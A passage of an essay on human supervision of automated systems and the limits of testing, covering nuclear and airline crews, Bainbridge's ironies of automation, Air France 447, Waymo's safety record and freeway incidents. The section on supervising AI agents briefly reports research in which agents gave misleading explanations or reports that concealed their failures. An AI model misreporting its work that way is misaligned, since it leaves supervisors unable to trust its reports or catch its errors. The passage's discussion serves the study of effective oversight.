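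The 10 per cent figure is also not the probability of an accident. The simulated plants stayed safe throughout, and a crew that followed the procedures mechanically would eventually have reached steps that prevented serious damage to the core, though the plant's condition would have become considerably worse first. Roth and colleagues argued that nobody can write procedures for every combination of faults and every order of symptoms. In the second plant's version of the leak, a suitable procedure existed, but several crews couldn't reach it by following the instructions, because the symptoms appeared at the wrong moments. Some people instead conclude from the simulations that the crews' reasoning was unnecessary, and others that the procedures need rewriting to cover the missing cases.

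The experimenters chose faults that were difficult but solvable, and nobody knows how closely these resemble the ones that will occur. Crews in a simulator also expect trouble and know that nobody will get hurt. The NRC has commissioned work on how accurately operators' performance in simulator examinations reflects what they would do in a real emergency, but this is very hard to establish because there are few real emergencies to compare with.

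### Familiar emergencies in an unfamiliar form

Airline pilots repeatedly practise a fairly small set of emergencies. In *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress*, Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues (2023) discuss what happens when an emergency catches pilots unprepared. They distinguish startle from surprise. Startle is an automatic reaction to something sudden and intense, such as a loud bang, while surprise occurs when what a person perceives doesn't match what they expected. Startle can disrupt complex movements for up to 10 seconds and impair thinking for 30 to 60 seconds. Surprise can last longer if the person has to form a new understanding of the situation.

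Casner and colleagues (2013) tested airline pilots in a simulator on three emergencies that pilots train for: a stall, wind shear close to the ground and an engine failure on take-off. The pilots responded well and in similar ways when an emergency was presented as it is in training, but more slowly and less often correctly when it came unexpectedly.

The experiment tested whether pilots would recognise that a rule they knew applied to each of these emergencies, so it did not test knowledge-based behaviour in the strict sense. The pilots had apparently learned to respond partly to cues from the training session, such as the expected sequence of events, and did less well without them. An examiner who had watched only the familiar versions would have overestimated the pilots, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use human examination results as the standard for a machine.

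Training can reduce the problem. In a later simulator experiment, pilots who had practised with varied, unpredictable scenarios handled an unexpected situation better than pilots who had practised with predictable ones.

Casner's group also investigated which flying skills pilots retain after years of using automation. They asked 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, with an average of nearly 18,000 flying hours, to fly a simulator with different amounts of automatic help. Only two said they even sometimes practised flying without automation. The pilots' manual skills were nevertheless mostly intact. They scanned the instruments and followed the assigned courses well, but were less good at holding the assigned speed, especially during an abandoned landing.

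The pilots did much worse at keeping track of the flight without the computer that normally handles navigation. They could still operate the older radio equipment, but seven of the 16 misjudged the point at which to abandon an approach, six failed to fly the published heading afterwards, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the arrival, approach and abandoned landing without a significant error.

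The researchers then made some instruments fail, having secretly switched off the system that warns of such failures. The pilots nearly always noticed and remarked that something was wrong. What they did next varied:

| Failure | Checked other instruments | Identified the problem | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot's altimeter lagged | 11 of 16 | 13 of 16 | 12 strayed from the assigned altitude |
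| Pilot's heading indicator was wrong | 10 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 6 strayed from the assigned heading |
| All airspeed readings were wrong | 15 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 15 came close enough to a stall to set off the warning |

The airspeed failure was the hardest because no instrument showed the true speed. Half of the pilots set off the stall warning at most twice before they solved the problem, but the other half set it off between four and 13 times. At the first warning, 14 pilots correctly lowered the nose, but only five added power. Pilots who reported some recent practice with puzzling instrument readings did no better, possibly because they had practised only a few standard failures.

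This is closer to the knowledge level, and it suggests that noticing a problem is the easier part. But the pilots had less help than on a real flight, because the copilot worked for the researchers and had been told not to point out problems or suggest solutions. Nobody had tested the same pilots years earlier, so the experiment shows which skills were weak but can't prove that they had faded.

### Malfunctions that end well

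Accident investigators examine human failures in great detail but usually don't hear about flights on which people handled a problem successfully. A NASA report gives two examples of such flights. In one, smoke filled the cockpit, the electrical systems began to fail and the displays went black, but the crew landed and everyone got out unhurt. In the other, a warning light came on at 35,000 feet, the first officer ran the checklist, and the flight carried on normally. According to the report, emergencies and abnormal situations occur on aircraft every day.

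In 2013, a joint working group of the American aviation authorities and industry estimated that crews dealt with an aircraft malfunction on about one flight in five. It used records made by trained observers who sit in the cockpit on ordinary flights. A later report sponsored by the FAA examined what pilots contribute to safety, both on routine flights and in mishaps, and concluded that they still play a vital part in managing risk.

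These successes far outnumber the failures. *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity*, a study of trainee pilots, gives a recent rate of 0.14 fatal accidents per million flights. If a fifth of flights have a malfunction, that is about 200,000 in every million. Even if every fatal accident began with a malfunction, crews would land well over a million such flights safely for each one that ended in a fatal accident.

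That is an excellent record, but most of it probably reflects rule-based behaviour. A checklist covers the typical malfunction, as it did for the warning light at 35,000 feet, and some malfunctions are harmless whatever the crew does. Pilots' reports don't help much in identifying the rest. Diarra and colleagues cite 902 reports of surprise that pilots and others submitted to an American safety database between 1994 and 2013. Reporting is voluntary, so the database has no record of how often surprises went unreported. Surprises seem to be fairly common in flying, and most have no effect on the outcome.

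Any estimate of how reliable crews are when no rule fits depends on how often that happens. If one malfunction in a thousand has no suitable checklist, crews face about 200 such cases per million flights. There are 0.14 fatal accidents per million flights, so crews would lose fewer than one aircraft per thousand such cases. If only one malfunction in 100,000 has no suitable checklist, crews face about two cases per million flights and could lose the aircraft in up to 7 per cent of them. Observers could narrow this range considerably by recording, for each malfunction, whether the crew had a procedure for it and whether it worked.

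## Can a human supervisor take over when the rules run out?

The nuclear crews that Roth and colleagues studied were already dealing with an emergency when their procedures stopped fitting it. But a supervisor of a highly automated system may have done little but watch for hours, and has to find out what the machine has been doing before deciding how to respond. Automating the routine work and leaving the unforeseen to people requires this supervisor to be ready to take over, sometimes within a minute.

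### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating a process can make the operator's job harder. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate as much as they can and leave the rest, which tends to include the hardest cases, to the operators. Automation also takes away the routine work through which operators used to learn the process.

Her paper appeared in the same year as Rasmussen's and mentions his three levels only in passing. They are still a good way to set out her argument, because automation takes away something different at each level.

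At the skill level, operators lose their timing and their sense of how strongly to act. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner makes it swing around the target. After months of only watching, an experienced operator may control it like a beginner again. If the process starts swinging after they take over, they can't easily tell whether the cause is a fault in the plant or their own handling. They are also likely to take over when something is wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

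At the rule level, procedures can't cover every event, so employers expect operators to notice the gaps and fill them. Bainbridge found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then put them in the control room to provide intelligence. *The ironies of human factors* applies her idea to training and procedures in general, which can add to the problems they are meant to solve.

Knowledge-based behaviour suffers most, because it depends on two things that watching the process doesn't provide. One is long-term knowledge of how the process behaves. People build this up by acting on the process and seeing the results, and they find it harder to recall if they seldom use it. Bainbridge compared unused knowledge to a school subject that someone passed an exam in and never thought about again. The other is a current picture of the process, made up of predictions and decisions the operator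 has already worked out. Operators who controlled plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to form this picture, but an operator who has to act at once must do so without it.

These two losses need different remedies. Simulator practice can maintain long-term knowledge, but an operator who practised last week may still not know what the plant has been doing for the past hour.

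Monitoring the system is also difficult. Automatic control can hide a developing fault by correcting for it until it no longer can, so the operator may learn of the problem only when it is already serious. And if engineers installed a computer because it makes better decisions than a person, the operator can't check each decision as the computer makes it. Bainbridge thought the operator could at most judge whether the results looked acceptable.

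Bainbridge suggested that a process should stop automatically if stopping it is cheap and simple. If a failure develops within seconds, only an automatic response is fast enough. If no reliable response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. For slower failures, well-practised actions can give the operator time to think. Operators could also control the process by hand for part of each shift, or practise in simulators. Trainers can't simulate unknown faults, so they should teach general strategies. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

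This short theoretical paper draws on other people's studies, mostly of process plants and cockpits. It explains why supervisors might fail but not how often they do.

### Air France flight 447

On the night of 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet between Rio de Janeiro and Paris. The autopilot was flying, the captain had gone to rest, and two co-pilots were at the controls. Ice crystals then blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft hit the Atlantic 4 minutes and 23 seconds later, killing all 228 people on board.

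The original fault was brief, with each airspeed display wrong for about a minute at most before the aircraft stalled. There was a rule for it, a procedure in which pilots ignore the speed readings and set a known combination of pitch and engine thrust. So the accident began at the skill and rule levels, and the crew needed to reason only because the simpler responses had failed.

The co-pilot who was flying moved the stick rapidly from side to side, nearly as far as it would go, and pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute and lost speed. His large corrections resemble those of Bainbridge's out-of-practice operator, but the French investigators found that neither co-pilot had ever trained to fly by hand at high altitude. He seems to have lacked this skill from the start, so the accident is poor evidence that automation had eroded it. The loss of airspeed readings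 had also changed how the controls responded.

Within about ten seconds, both co-pilots had noticed that the speeds were wrong, but neither asked for the procedure. They had practised it some months earlier in a simulator, in a scenario set shortly after take-off with no warning messages. This time the cockpit screen filled with messages, but none indicated that the airspeeds disagreed. Crews in earlier incidents of this kind at cruising height hadn't carried out the emergency manoeuvre either, so the problem wasn't limited to these two pilots.

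To recover by reasoning, the pilots would have had to realise that an aircraft climbing so steeply at that height must be losing speed. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. The pilot flying may have thought they were going too fast. The aircraft's logic then made the situation much harder to understand. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers rejected the readings that triggered the stall warning, so the warning stopped. When the pilot flying lowered the nose, which was the right response, the readings became valid and the warning started again.

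The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, when the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. The co-pilots told him that they had lost control and had tried everything. He had nearly 11,000 flying hours, but he hadn't seen the climb and knew almost nothing about the current situation.

The investigators concluded that the industry's safety model assumed a crew would first keep the aircraft under control and then find the right procedure. A crew that can't control the aircraft is unlikely to find the procedure. This is a serious objection to relying on people to handle unforeseen events, because this crew failed to handle an event that engineers had foreseen.

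In May 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter, reversing a 2023 acquittal. According to ETV Bharat's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026), the presiding judge said that the lower court had overlooked the chain of causes in which the pilots acted. Daily Sabah's *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009 crash* reports that the court faulted Airbus for underestimating the sensor problem and Air France for not training its pilots to handle it. Air France's lawyer had told the court that the airline could have provided high-altitude training but had sincerely believed it was unnecessary. Both companies said they would appeal, according to Newsday (2026). If the judgment stands, a French company that relies on people as its backup may be held responsible if it fails to prepare them.

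### Experiments on automation that fails

Researchers usually study takeover by letting people get used to an automated task and then making the automation fail. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris published an influential experiment of this kind in 1995. Participants chose routes in a car navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that recommends decisions using stored rules. The experiment compared five levels of automation, from participants deciding alone to participants watching the program decide everything.

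When the program failed, people who had relied on it took longer to decide for themselves, and full automation caused the most difficulty. They still knew the basic facts but understood less of what those facts meant. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from working on the problem to passively receiving information about it. People understood the current situation less well but had not lost the skill of choosing a route, since one experiment is too short for that.

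Slides from SA Technologies, Endsley's company, divide the difficulty of taking over into detecting that a system has failed and understanding what state it is in. An alarm immediately alerted the crew of Air France flight 447 to a failure, but they never understood that the aircraft had stalled.

In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), thirty people did a fast-moving control task while the experimenters varied whether the person or the computer thought of the options, chose one and carried it out. Performance improved most when the computer carried out the actions, but only while the automation was working. After a failure, people recovered worse if they had not been carrying out the actions themselves. Letting the computer choose the option did less harm, and people were more aware of the situation then.

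In a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, Linda Onnasch and colleagues found that more automation improved routine performance and tended to reduce workload, but people understood the situation less well and performed worse when the automation failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. The harm was most likely when automation moved from analysing information to selecting the action. On Rasmussen's decision ladder, this is roughly where the operator no longer has to work out what to do. In the 1999 experiment, however, the main harm came from automating the execution of the action, so the exact boundary is uncertain.

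Jamieson and Skraaning then looked for the same trade-off in realistic work. In a study published in 2020, licensed operators controlled a simulated nuclear plant with different degrees of automation, but the expected trade-off didn't appear.

Several differences could explain this. Many laboratory participants are students who have just learned a simple task, and the automation under test does most of it. When the automation fails, they have few other sources of information. Licensed operators have years of training, colleagues, alarms and many other displays, and they keep working on the rest of the plant while one function runs automatically. They may therefore understand the state of the plant well enough to cope when that function stops.

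The experiment may also have missed a real effect. Christopher Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues replied that the nuclear study had used an unsuitable kind of automation, had not properly measured routine performance and had assessed the operators' awareness badly. They added that the study may have had too few participants to detect the trade-off, and that the operators' ratings partly supported the trade-off.

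These criticisms are good reasons not to treat the nuclear result as a refutation, but the laboratory results don't show that a trained crew would lose as much as a student does. A designer can reasonably expect some loss when a person has only one automated task to watch, but should test the actual crew before assuming the same loss in a control room.

None of these experiments tests the part of Bainbridge's argument about knowledge that fades over years. The evidence from the Boeing 747 pilots described earlier, who were weaker at navigation than at handling the aircraft, comes closer to doing so.

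### Displays for faults nobody foresaw

If supervisors mainly lack an up-to-date understanding of the process, a display that shows how the whole process is working might help them regain it. One hope for ecological displays is that they will do this by showing the physical relationships that a fault would disturb.

Klaus Christoffersen, Christopher Hunter and Kim Vicente tested an ecological display for six months, an unusually long period. Six people operated DURESS, the simulated plant with two reservoirs, for about an hour each weekday. Half used the ecological display and the others a conventional one.

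In normal operation, people using the ecological display were no faster on average, but their times were more consistent. They were also generally better at detecting and diagnosing faults. Those who thought about what the display showed developed a well-organised understanding of the process, but those who relied on its surface appearance could end up with shallow knowledge. Only six people took part, so individual differences like these could account for much of the result.

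Bainbridge had already wondered in 1983 how much operators would learn from a display that made thinking unnecessary, since people remember information better when they have had to think about its meaning. Such a display may help an operator handle a fault but give them less practice for handling later ones.

Catherine Burns and colleagues published a more realistic trial in 2008. Licensed operators in a full-scale nuclear simulator used traditional displays, a more modern design or ecological displays, in scenarios with and without procedures. The ecological displays improved the operators' awareness when there was no procedure, mainly while they were detecting the problem. When there was a procedure, the ecological displays had no clear benefit, and operators using them did worse on some individual measures.

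The benefit appeared in unforeseen events, which is encouraging for anyone relying on supervisors to handle them. But the displays helped with noticing and understanding, and they may not help crews bring a plant back under control. An authority would need to see crews do that with the displays.

### Leaving one pilot alone in cruise

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise on long flights while the other sleeps. EASA commissioned research on whether this would be as safe as having two pilots in the cockpit. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated". EASA summarises the result similarly and adds that the research used current cockpits as its reference.

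In the concept the project tested, one pilot is away from the controls for 150 minutes, including time to wake up and hear what has happened. Earlier studies had found that people can remain groggy for up to 35 minutes after waking. The project's simulator experiment found no effect of grogginess on how crews performed after an interrupted rest, but it had few participants. Crews found it hard to work as a team again, partly because the resting pilot had been out of touch with the flight for so long. In another experiment, most participants struggled to follow a procedure that required the waking pilot to wait before helping. They thought it especially unrealistic if that pilot was the captain.

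The emergency on flight 447 lasted less than five minutes, so a second pilot following the waiting procedure might not have been allowed to help before it was over.

A pilot alone also has nobody to check his or her actions, and Rutten and colleagues found no technical or procedural replacement for that check. Nobody is there to notice if the pilot falls ill, either. One simulation study suggested that a colleague takes about 90 seconds on average to notice, and existing sensors are less reliable than a colleague, especially when the pilot is only partly incapacitated. The pilot may also need the toilet before the planned rest period ends, because healthy pilots go a little over two hours between visits on average and the rest period is longer.

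The researchers found that nobody has yet shown the arrangement to be equally safe, but they didn't show that it is dangerous. Manufacturers hadn't given them details of some of their planned systems, so the researchers couldn't judge how well these would work. Having a second pilot doesn't guarantee safety either. On flight 447, the other co-pilot noticed the climb and repeatedly told his colleague to descend, but the correction that followed was too small.

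### People supervising AI agents

An AI agent is a program that carries out a multi-step task, such as changing software or making purchases, without a person specifying each step. Developers commonly rely on a human supervisor to catch its mistakes. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to this supervision and argue that extended use of agents weakens the abilities supervisors need.

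The position paper draws much of its evidence from other kinds of automation or from people's accounts of their own work, but the problems it describes are familiar. Agents ask for permission so often that users stop paying attention to what they are approving. In interviews, experienced software developers said they trusted an agent's plan to describe what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Some felt so distant from the code that they had trouble fixing simple faults in it.

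Bainbridge's point about checking decisions applies more strongly to agents. An autopilot's supervisor knows roughly what the autopilot should do next, but an agent may reach the same goal in many ways, so its supervisor often has no expected action to compare with the actual one. The agent may also be the main source of information about its own work, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents gave misleading explanations or reports that concealed failures. Supervisors therefore need information that doesn't come from the agent, such as a record of which files or accounts it has changed.

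The comparison with flight 447 is weakest on time pressure, because many agents can stop and wait, while an aircraft can't. Bainbridge thought that people without time pressure could be impressive problem solvers. The extra time helps only if the supervisor notices the problem before the agent does something irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

The supervisor's time to respond depends partly on how the system asks for help. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a gate, where nothing happens until a person approves, from a switch, where the system proceeds unless a person intervenes. On the ten-point scale of automation described earlier, the change from gate to switch comes between points 5 and 6. A gate gives the supervisor time to think but can produce so many requests that people approve them without reading. A switch avoids these requests,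 but the supervisor has to notice the problem unprompted.

Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, describes how designers can also let supervisors do more than stop an automated process. Supervisors could pause it, take over part of it or temporarily change one of its limits before it resumes. Such options could have helped the pilots in the Garmin Autoland emergency, who had to accept all of the system's emergency functions or none. Herrmann also suggests that people could intervene to learn. For example, a plant operator with a spare pump ready might ignore a warning that the old one is about to fail, to see whether the prediction is right. Such experiments would give supervisors some of the practice that automation takes away.

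Evidence that routine use of AI weakens unaided performance is still thin. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, describe the closest case, a study of colonoscopy at several medical centres. After doctors began using AI to help find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of examinations done without AI, down from 28.4 per cent. The study was observational, so differences in patients or effort may explain some of the fall. Spotting a growth also relies mostly on trained recognition, and the ability to reason about an unfamiliar failure might fade faster or slower.

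Gan and Gan also built a mathematical model of an organisation that uses both people and an automated checker to find errors. In one illustration, improving the checker raises the share of errors the organisation detects from 86.8 to 99.3 per cent while the checker works. But the organisation then stops paying for routine human practice, so when the checker first fails, the staff detect only 21.5 per cent of errors, compared with 75 per cent if the organisation had kept the poorer checker. These figures follow from the model's assumptions and are not measurements, but they show how a sensible manager could end up with a weak backup.

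Retraining people after the failure may be too late. Suppose staff lose 10 per cent of their checking ability each month, and new training takes four months to have any effect. To still have the required ability through the third month of losses, they must start with

1 ÷ 0.9³ = 1.37

times that ability, or 37 per cent more than they need.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Supervisors must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override or stop it, and remain aware of their own tendency to trust it too much. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The EU has postponed these obligations to December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and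 to August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

Baum and Laux argue that this kind of oversight requires a person who is prepared and able to intervene effectively, so a stop button with someone sitting next to it is not enough. As Gan and Gan point out, the Act doesn't specify how supervisors should stay competent when AI does the routine work. It also doesn't specify how anyone should check their competence.

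Older industries at least set minimum amounts of practice. An American reactor operator must work seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter to keep an active licence, and an airline pilot needs three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. The number of shifts is a poor measure of reasoning, because an operator can complete all of them without anything going wrong. The yearly operating test and the required practice of abnormal events are more useful. A comparable test for supervisors of AI agents would involve planting errors in an agent's work, switching off the automated checks and counting how many errors the supervisor finds.

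## Can testing vouch for behaviour in situations nobody foresaw?

An authority that licenses a machine on its performance uses the machine's past operation to predict its future behaviour. This requires a long enough record and future conditions that resemble those in the record. Statisticians can calculate how long the record must be, and for the most dangerous functions it is far longer than anyone can test.

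### How long a clean record has to be

Suppose a machine fails at random, at a constant rate of r failures per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is exp(−rT). If the true rate were r or worse, a clean run of T hours would therefore have at most that chance of happening. An examiner who sees one can say that the rate is below r with a confidence of

C = 1 − exp(−rT)

For 95 per cent confidence, exp(−rT) has to be 0.05, which makes rT about 3. The test must last

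T ≈ 3 ÷ r

Showing that a system fails less than once in 1,000 hours takes about 3,000 hours of testing without a failure, or roughly four months. The target for catastrophic failures in airliners is one in a billion hours, and showing that an airliner meets it would take 3 billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need 340 years.

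Two 1993 papers made this argument about software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) used a target ten times stricter, one failure in a billion ten-hour flights (10 billion hours). They calculated that testers would wait, on average, over a million years for the first failure with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

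The other paper, Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), defended the target of one failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft carries many critical systems. Authorities therefore have good reason to demand this rate, although nobody can demonstrate it by testing.

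According to Littlewood and Strigini, an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing should expect an even chance that it will fail within the next 1,000. To conclude that the program is more reliable than that, the observer has to start with a favourable opinion of it. In one of their examples, someone who tests a program for 1,000 hours and wants to claim that it will typically run for a million hours before failing must have more or less believed that before the test began.

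Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so showing with 95 per cent confidence that a car does no worse takes

3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. If one person died along the way, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent, instead of just showing that it is below a limit, would take 8.8 billion miles and about 96 deaths. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million clean miles would be enough for them.

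In a 2025 exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers, Derek Jones called Kalra and Paddock's longest estimate, 400 years to drive the 8.8 billion miles, "just silly", because 100,000 cars driving an hour a day could cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether to allow cars into mass use. A fleet of 100,000 would already be in mass use, and the public would bear the risk while the evidence accumulated.

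### Why the limit binds deterministic software

A program that always does the same thing can still have a failure rate, because its surroundings supply its inputs and nobody knows when they will supply one that exposes a fault. Software doesn't wear out, and its faults are there from the first day. For example, a landing-gear horn might fail to sound only when the gear sensor changes at the instant the aircraft descends through 500 feet. The program would fail identically every time this happened, but the days would be unpredictable, so the failures would look random to a pilot. To meet Butler and Finelli's target, a program that runs ten times a second may fail on no more than about one input in 360 trillion.

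Engineers can test a physical structure once under a heavy load instead of many times under lighter ones, because a bridge that holds 40 tonnes will also hold 20. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software generally lacks this continuity. It fails on particular combinations of events rather than when some quantity gets too large.

Finding and repairing faults helps less as testing goes on, because testing first finds the faults that cause frequent errors. Littlewood and Strigini cite a study of some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A repair may also introduce a new fault, and only another long run of the program can give confidence that it hasn't.

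Developers cannot easily get around the limits of testing by writing the program three times and letting the versions vote. If each version failed on one input in a million, independently of the others, two would fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But in an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 separately written versions of one program failed together far more often than independence would predict. Some inputs are hard to handle correctly, and different programmers make mistakes on the same ones. Butler and Finelli calculated that such a system could run for 100 years without a shared failure even if its rate of shared failures were a thousand times what its designers assumed.

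Certifiers of deterministic software therefore don't rely on test hours to show that it meets the target. The avionics standard that Littlewood and Strigini quote, a predecessor of DO-178C, set no numerical limit on software errors, because no method of estimating them gave results that deserved enough confidence. Authorities look instead at how the developers specified, reviewed and tested the program. Littlewood and Strigini considered this good practice but well short of a demonstration. Even a development process with a perfect record gives limited support. If an observer starts with no opinion and n projects out of n have met the target, the expected chance that the next one will is

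(n + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

which after ten successes is only 92 per cent.

Neither rule-following software nor a flexible machine has a statistical proof of extreme reliability, so supporters of fixed rules can't object to the flexible machine on that ground. The advantage of rule-following software is that people can read its rules and find reasons to trust them that don't depend on how many hours the software has run.

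Designers can also build a system so that its software doesn't need to be extremely reliable. Under British nuclear guidelines from around 1991, designers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed, so separate safety equipment had to provide any further reliability needed. Testers could support a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands with about 30,000 demands without a failure, which is feasible for a shutdown system. A monitor that confines a flexible controller lowers the reliability required of the controller in much the same way.

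### When the future differs from the test

A failure rate is constant only if the machine and its operating conditions stay the same. Strigini agrees with Koopman that they normally don't, but he still finds the constant-rate calculation useful as a best case, because a claim that is too strong even when nothing changes is certainly too strong in real life.

If an examiner puts a machine through the same simulated engine failure ten thousand times, varying the height and wind, and the machine never fails, the examiner can be 95 per cent confident that it would fail in fewer than about three in 10,000 such cases. That would be excellent evidence about engine failures drawn from the same range of heights and winds, but no evidence about how the machine would handle smoke in the cockpit.

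Ordinary traffic tests cars better than a script does, because it includes situations nobody thought of. If cars drove 300 million miles on public roads without a death, the resulting confidence in their fatality rate would cover every cause of death in those conditions, whether or not an engineer had listed it. This is the best statistical argument for licensing on performance. But an unlisted situation affects the result only as often as it occurs. One that arises once in a decade is probably missing from a year's driving, and by the time it occurs the cars may be running different software from the version tested.

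### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo, a driverless taxi company, has published by far the most evidence of this kind. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crash record with that of human drivers in the same places.

| Crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
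|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% fewer |

Waymo's cars were in roughly 180 crashes that injured someone, compared with about 1,020 expected for human drivers. They were in about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with an expected 58. The count includes crashes that were somebody else's fault.

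The comparison group is everyone driving a passenger vehicle in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, since dense areas have more crashes. It also raises the human drivers' injury crash rate because an estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported. Without this last adjustment, Waymo's cars would still have about 74 per cent fewer injury crashes.

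An independent study supports the same conclusion. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) examined crashes from 2021 to 2024, when Waymo had driven about 50 million driverless miles. Counting only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, the institute found that Waymo had 68 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. However, Waymo's total was only 64 crashes, and in Austin, where it had driven least, its crash rate was 4 per cent higher than that of human drivers. The institute's president, David Harkey, warned that the federal reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. Companies must report their crashes but not their mileage, which only Waymo volunteers.

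The average driver is a fairly low standard for comparison, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo can't calculate a crash rate for attentive, sober drivers because nobody records their mileage. The streets may also differ in ways the weighting misses. Jacobs notes in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that half of Waymo's crashes in the institute's study happened where the speed limit was under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes. These differences could explain part of the gap, but hardly most of a 95 per cent reduction in serious crashes.

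The evidence on deaths alone is still thin. Waymo's mileage is now close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure applies only if there are no deaths and the driving covers a mix of roads that includes freeways. Waymo itself said in July 2026 that fatal crashes were too rare for a direct comparison (reprinted in CleanTechnica, *Waymo Gets Scientific*, 2026).

### Closed lanes on the freeway

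Waymo opened its freeway rides to the public in late 2025. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars in the Bay Area drove through gaps in a line of cones into closed lanes, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). The company stopped the freeway rides and recalled its fleet of nearly 3,900 vehicles. According to the recall filing quoted in the article, the cars might fail to recognise a construction zone or might wrongly prioritise avoiding other freeway hazards, so in some cases a car may have detected the closure and driven in anyway.

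Waymo updated the software and returned to the freeways in July. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that another car tried the next day to get past Highway Patrol vehicles holding back traffic in San Francisco. Officers had to block it with their patrol cars. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo responded that the encounters on Route 101 had caused no collisions or injuries. It also suspended freeway rides in its other markets.

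Waymo's engineers knew about road works, just as airline pilots know about stalls. But the engineers seem not to have foreseen some of the forms a closure can take, or how it can combine with other traffic. A person who has never seen a particular arrangement of cones can still work out from the lorries and workers behind them that the lane is shut. This takes a little knowledge-based reasoning, which most drivers do without noticing.

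The November incidents also illustrate Littlewood and Strigini's warning about repairs. They happened despite corrective action after the May incidents, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Suppose the cars had been entering closures once every 100,000 freeway miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an update had cut this to a tenth, Waymo would need 3 million freeway miles without an incursion. Counting closures would be more informative than counting miles, since 300 varied closures handled correctly would put the failure rate below about 1 per cent per closure. The department has taken a similar approach. Before it considers lifting the ban, which does not cover city streets, it wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

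CBS News lists other, broadly similar problems. Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 after some passed stopped school buses, and it paused service in Georgia and Texas in May 2026 because cars were entering flooded streets.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars had a rule to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. According to the company's account, reprinted in CleanTechnica's *Autonomously Navigating the Real World* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

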